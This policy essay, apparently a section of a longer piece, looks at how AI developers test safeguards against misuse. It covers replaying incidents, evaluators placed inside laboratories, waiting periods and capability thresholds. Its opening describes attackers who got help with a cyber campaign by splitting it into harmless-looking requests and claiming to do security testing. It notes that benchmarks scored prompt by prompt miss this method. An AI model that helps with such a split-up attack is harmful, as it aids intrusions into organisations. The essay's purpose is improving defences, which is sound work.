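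In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers split the work into requests that looked harmless on their own and told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing.

A simulated network can test whether a model is capable of such a campaign. Testing the safeguards against it requires a series of requests, perhaps spread over several conversations or accounts, to see whether the developer notices the overall purpose. Some common tests still don't do this. Scale AI's list of cyber misuse prompts, for example, is scored by the share of individual prompts that obtain harmful help, so a model could do well on it and still help with every part of an attack split across several requests.

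Developers can turn an incident into a test by replaying it. After the breach of Hugging Face, which was not a case of deliberate misuse, OpenAI checked whether the safeguards on its public products would have stopped it. Axios quotes the company as saying it believes they would have. Developers could run the same check on each confirmed misuse case and then try variations, since attackers are likely to change their methods once the original is public.

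The policies partly allow for this. OpenAI's process for the EU lists a serious incident among the reasons to update a safety report, and Google uses its monitoring of released models to improve its tests and safeguards. But a company can update a report without changing the tests behind it. It would be more useful for companies to publish which test they changed after each confirmed case of misuse, or why no change was necessary.

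Real cases of misuse are an incomplete guide. Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they can't monitor people running open-weight models on their own computers. In biology, waiting for a real catastrophe before improving a test would defeat the test's purpose. OpenAI's 2025 framework says developers may need safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

### Evaluators inside laboratories and waiting periods

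Some access problems would be easier to solve if outside testers did not have to start afresh before each release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the law place evaluators inside frontier laboratories. He also called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause in AI development.

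Permanent evaluators could prepare tests while a model is still in training and check what changed between versions. They could also see failed runs that a company might leave out of its published report. But evaluators who work beside the developers every day may become reluctant to challenge them. This risk would be lower if someone other than the developer appointed and paid the evaluators.

Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This would give testers time for long simulated attacks and transcript reviews, though not for a human trial like Active Site's, which took more than a year to set up. The wait applies to using a model in AI development, so it would not necessarily delay a public release. A law aimed at misuse would need a separate minimum testing period before release.

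David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes established companies shaping rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford compliance staff that a new company can't. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would reduce the burden on small developers, but it would not settle who should write the tests. The risk of capture is a good reason not to give that job to the companies that have to pass them.

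OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal within hours of Amodei's, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. Common standards would keep cautious companies from losing ground to less careful rivals. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments should have.

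OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is easy to measure and doesn't depend on a particular hacking or biology task. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity limit also wouldn't reflect improvements from a better scaffold or a new tool, so it could trigger some of the necessary tests but could not safely be the only trigger.
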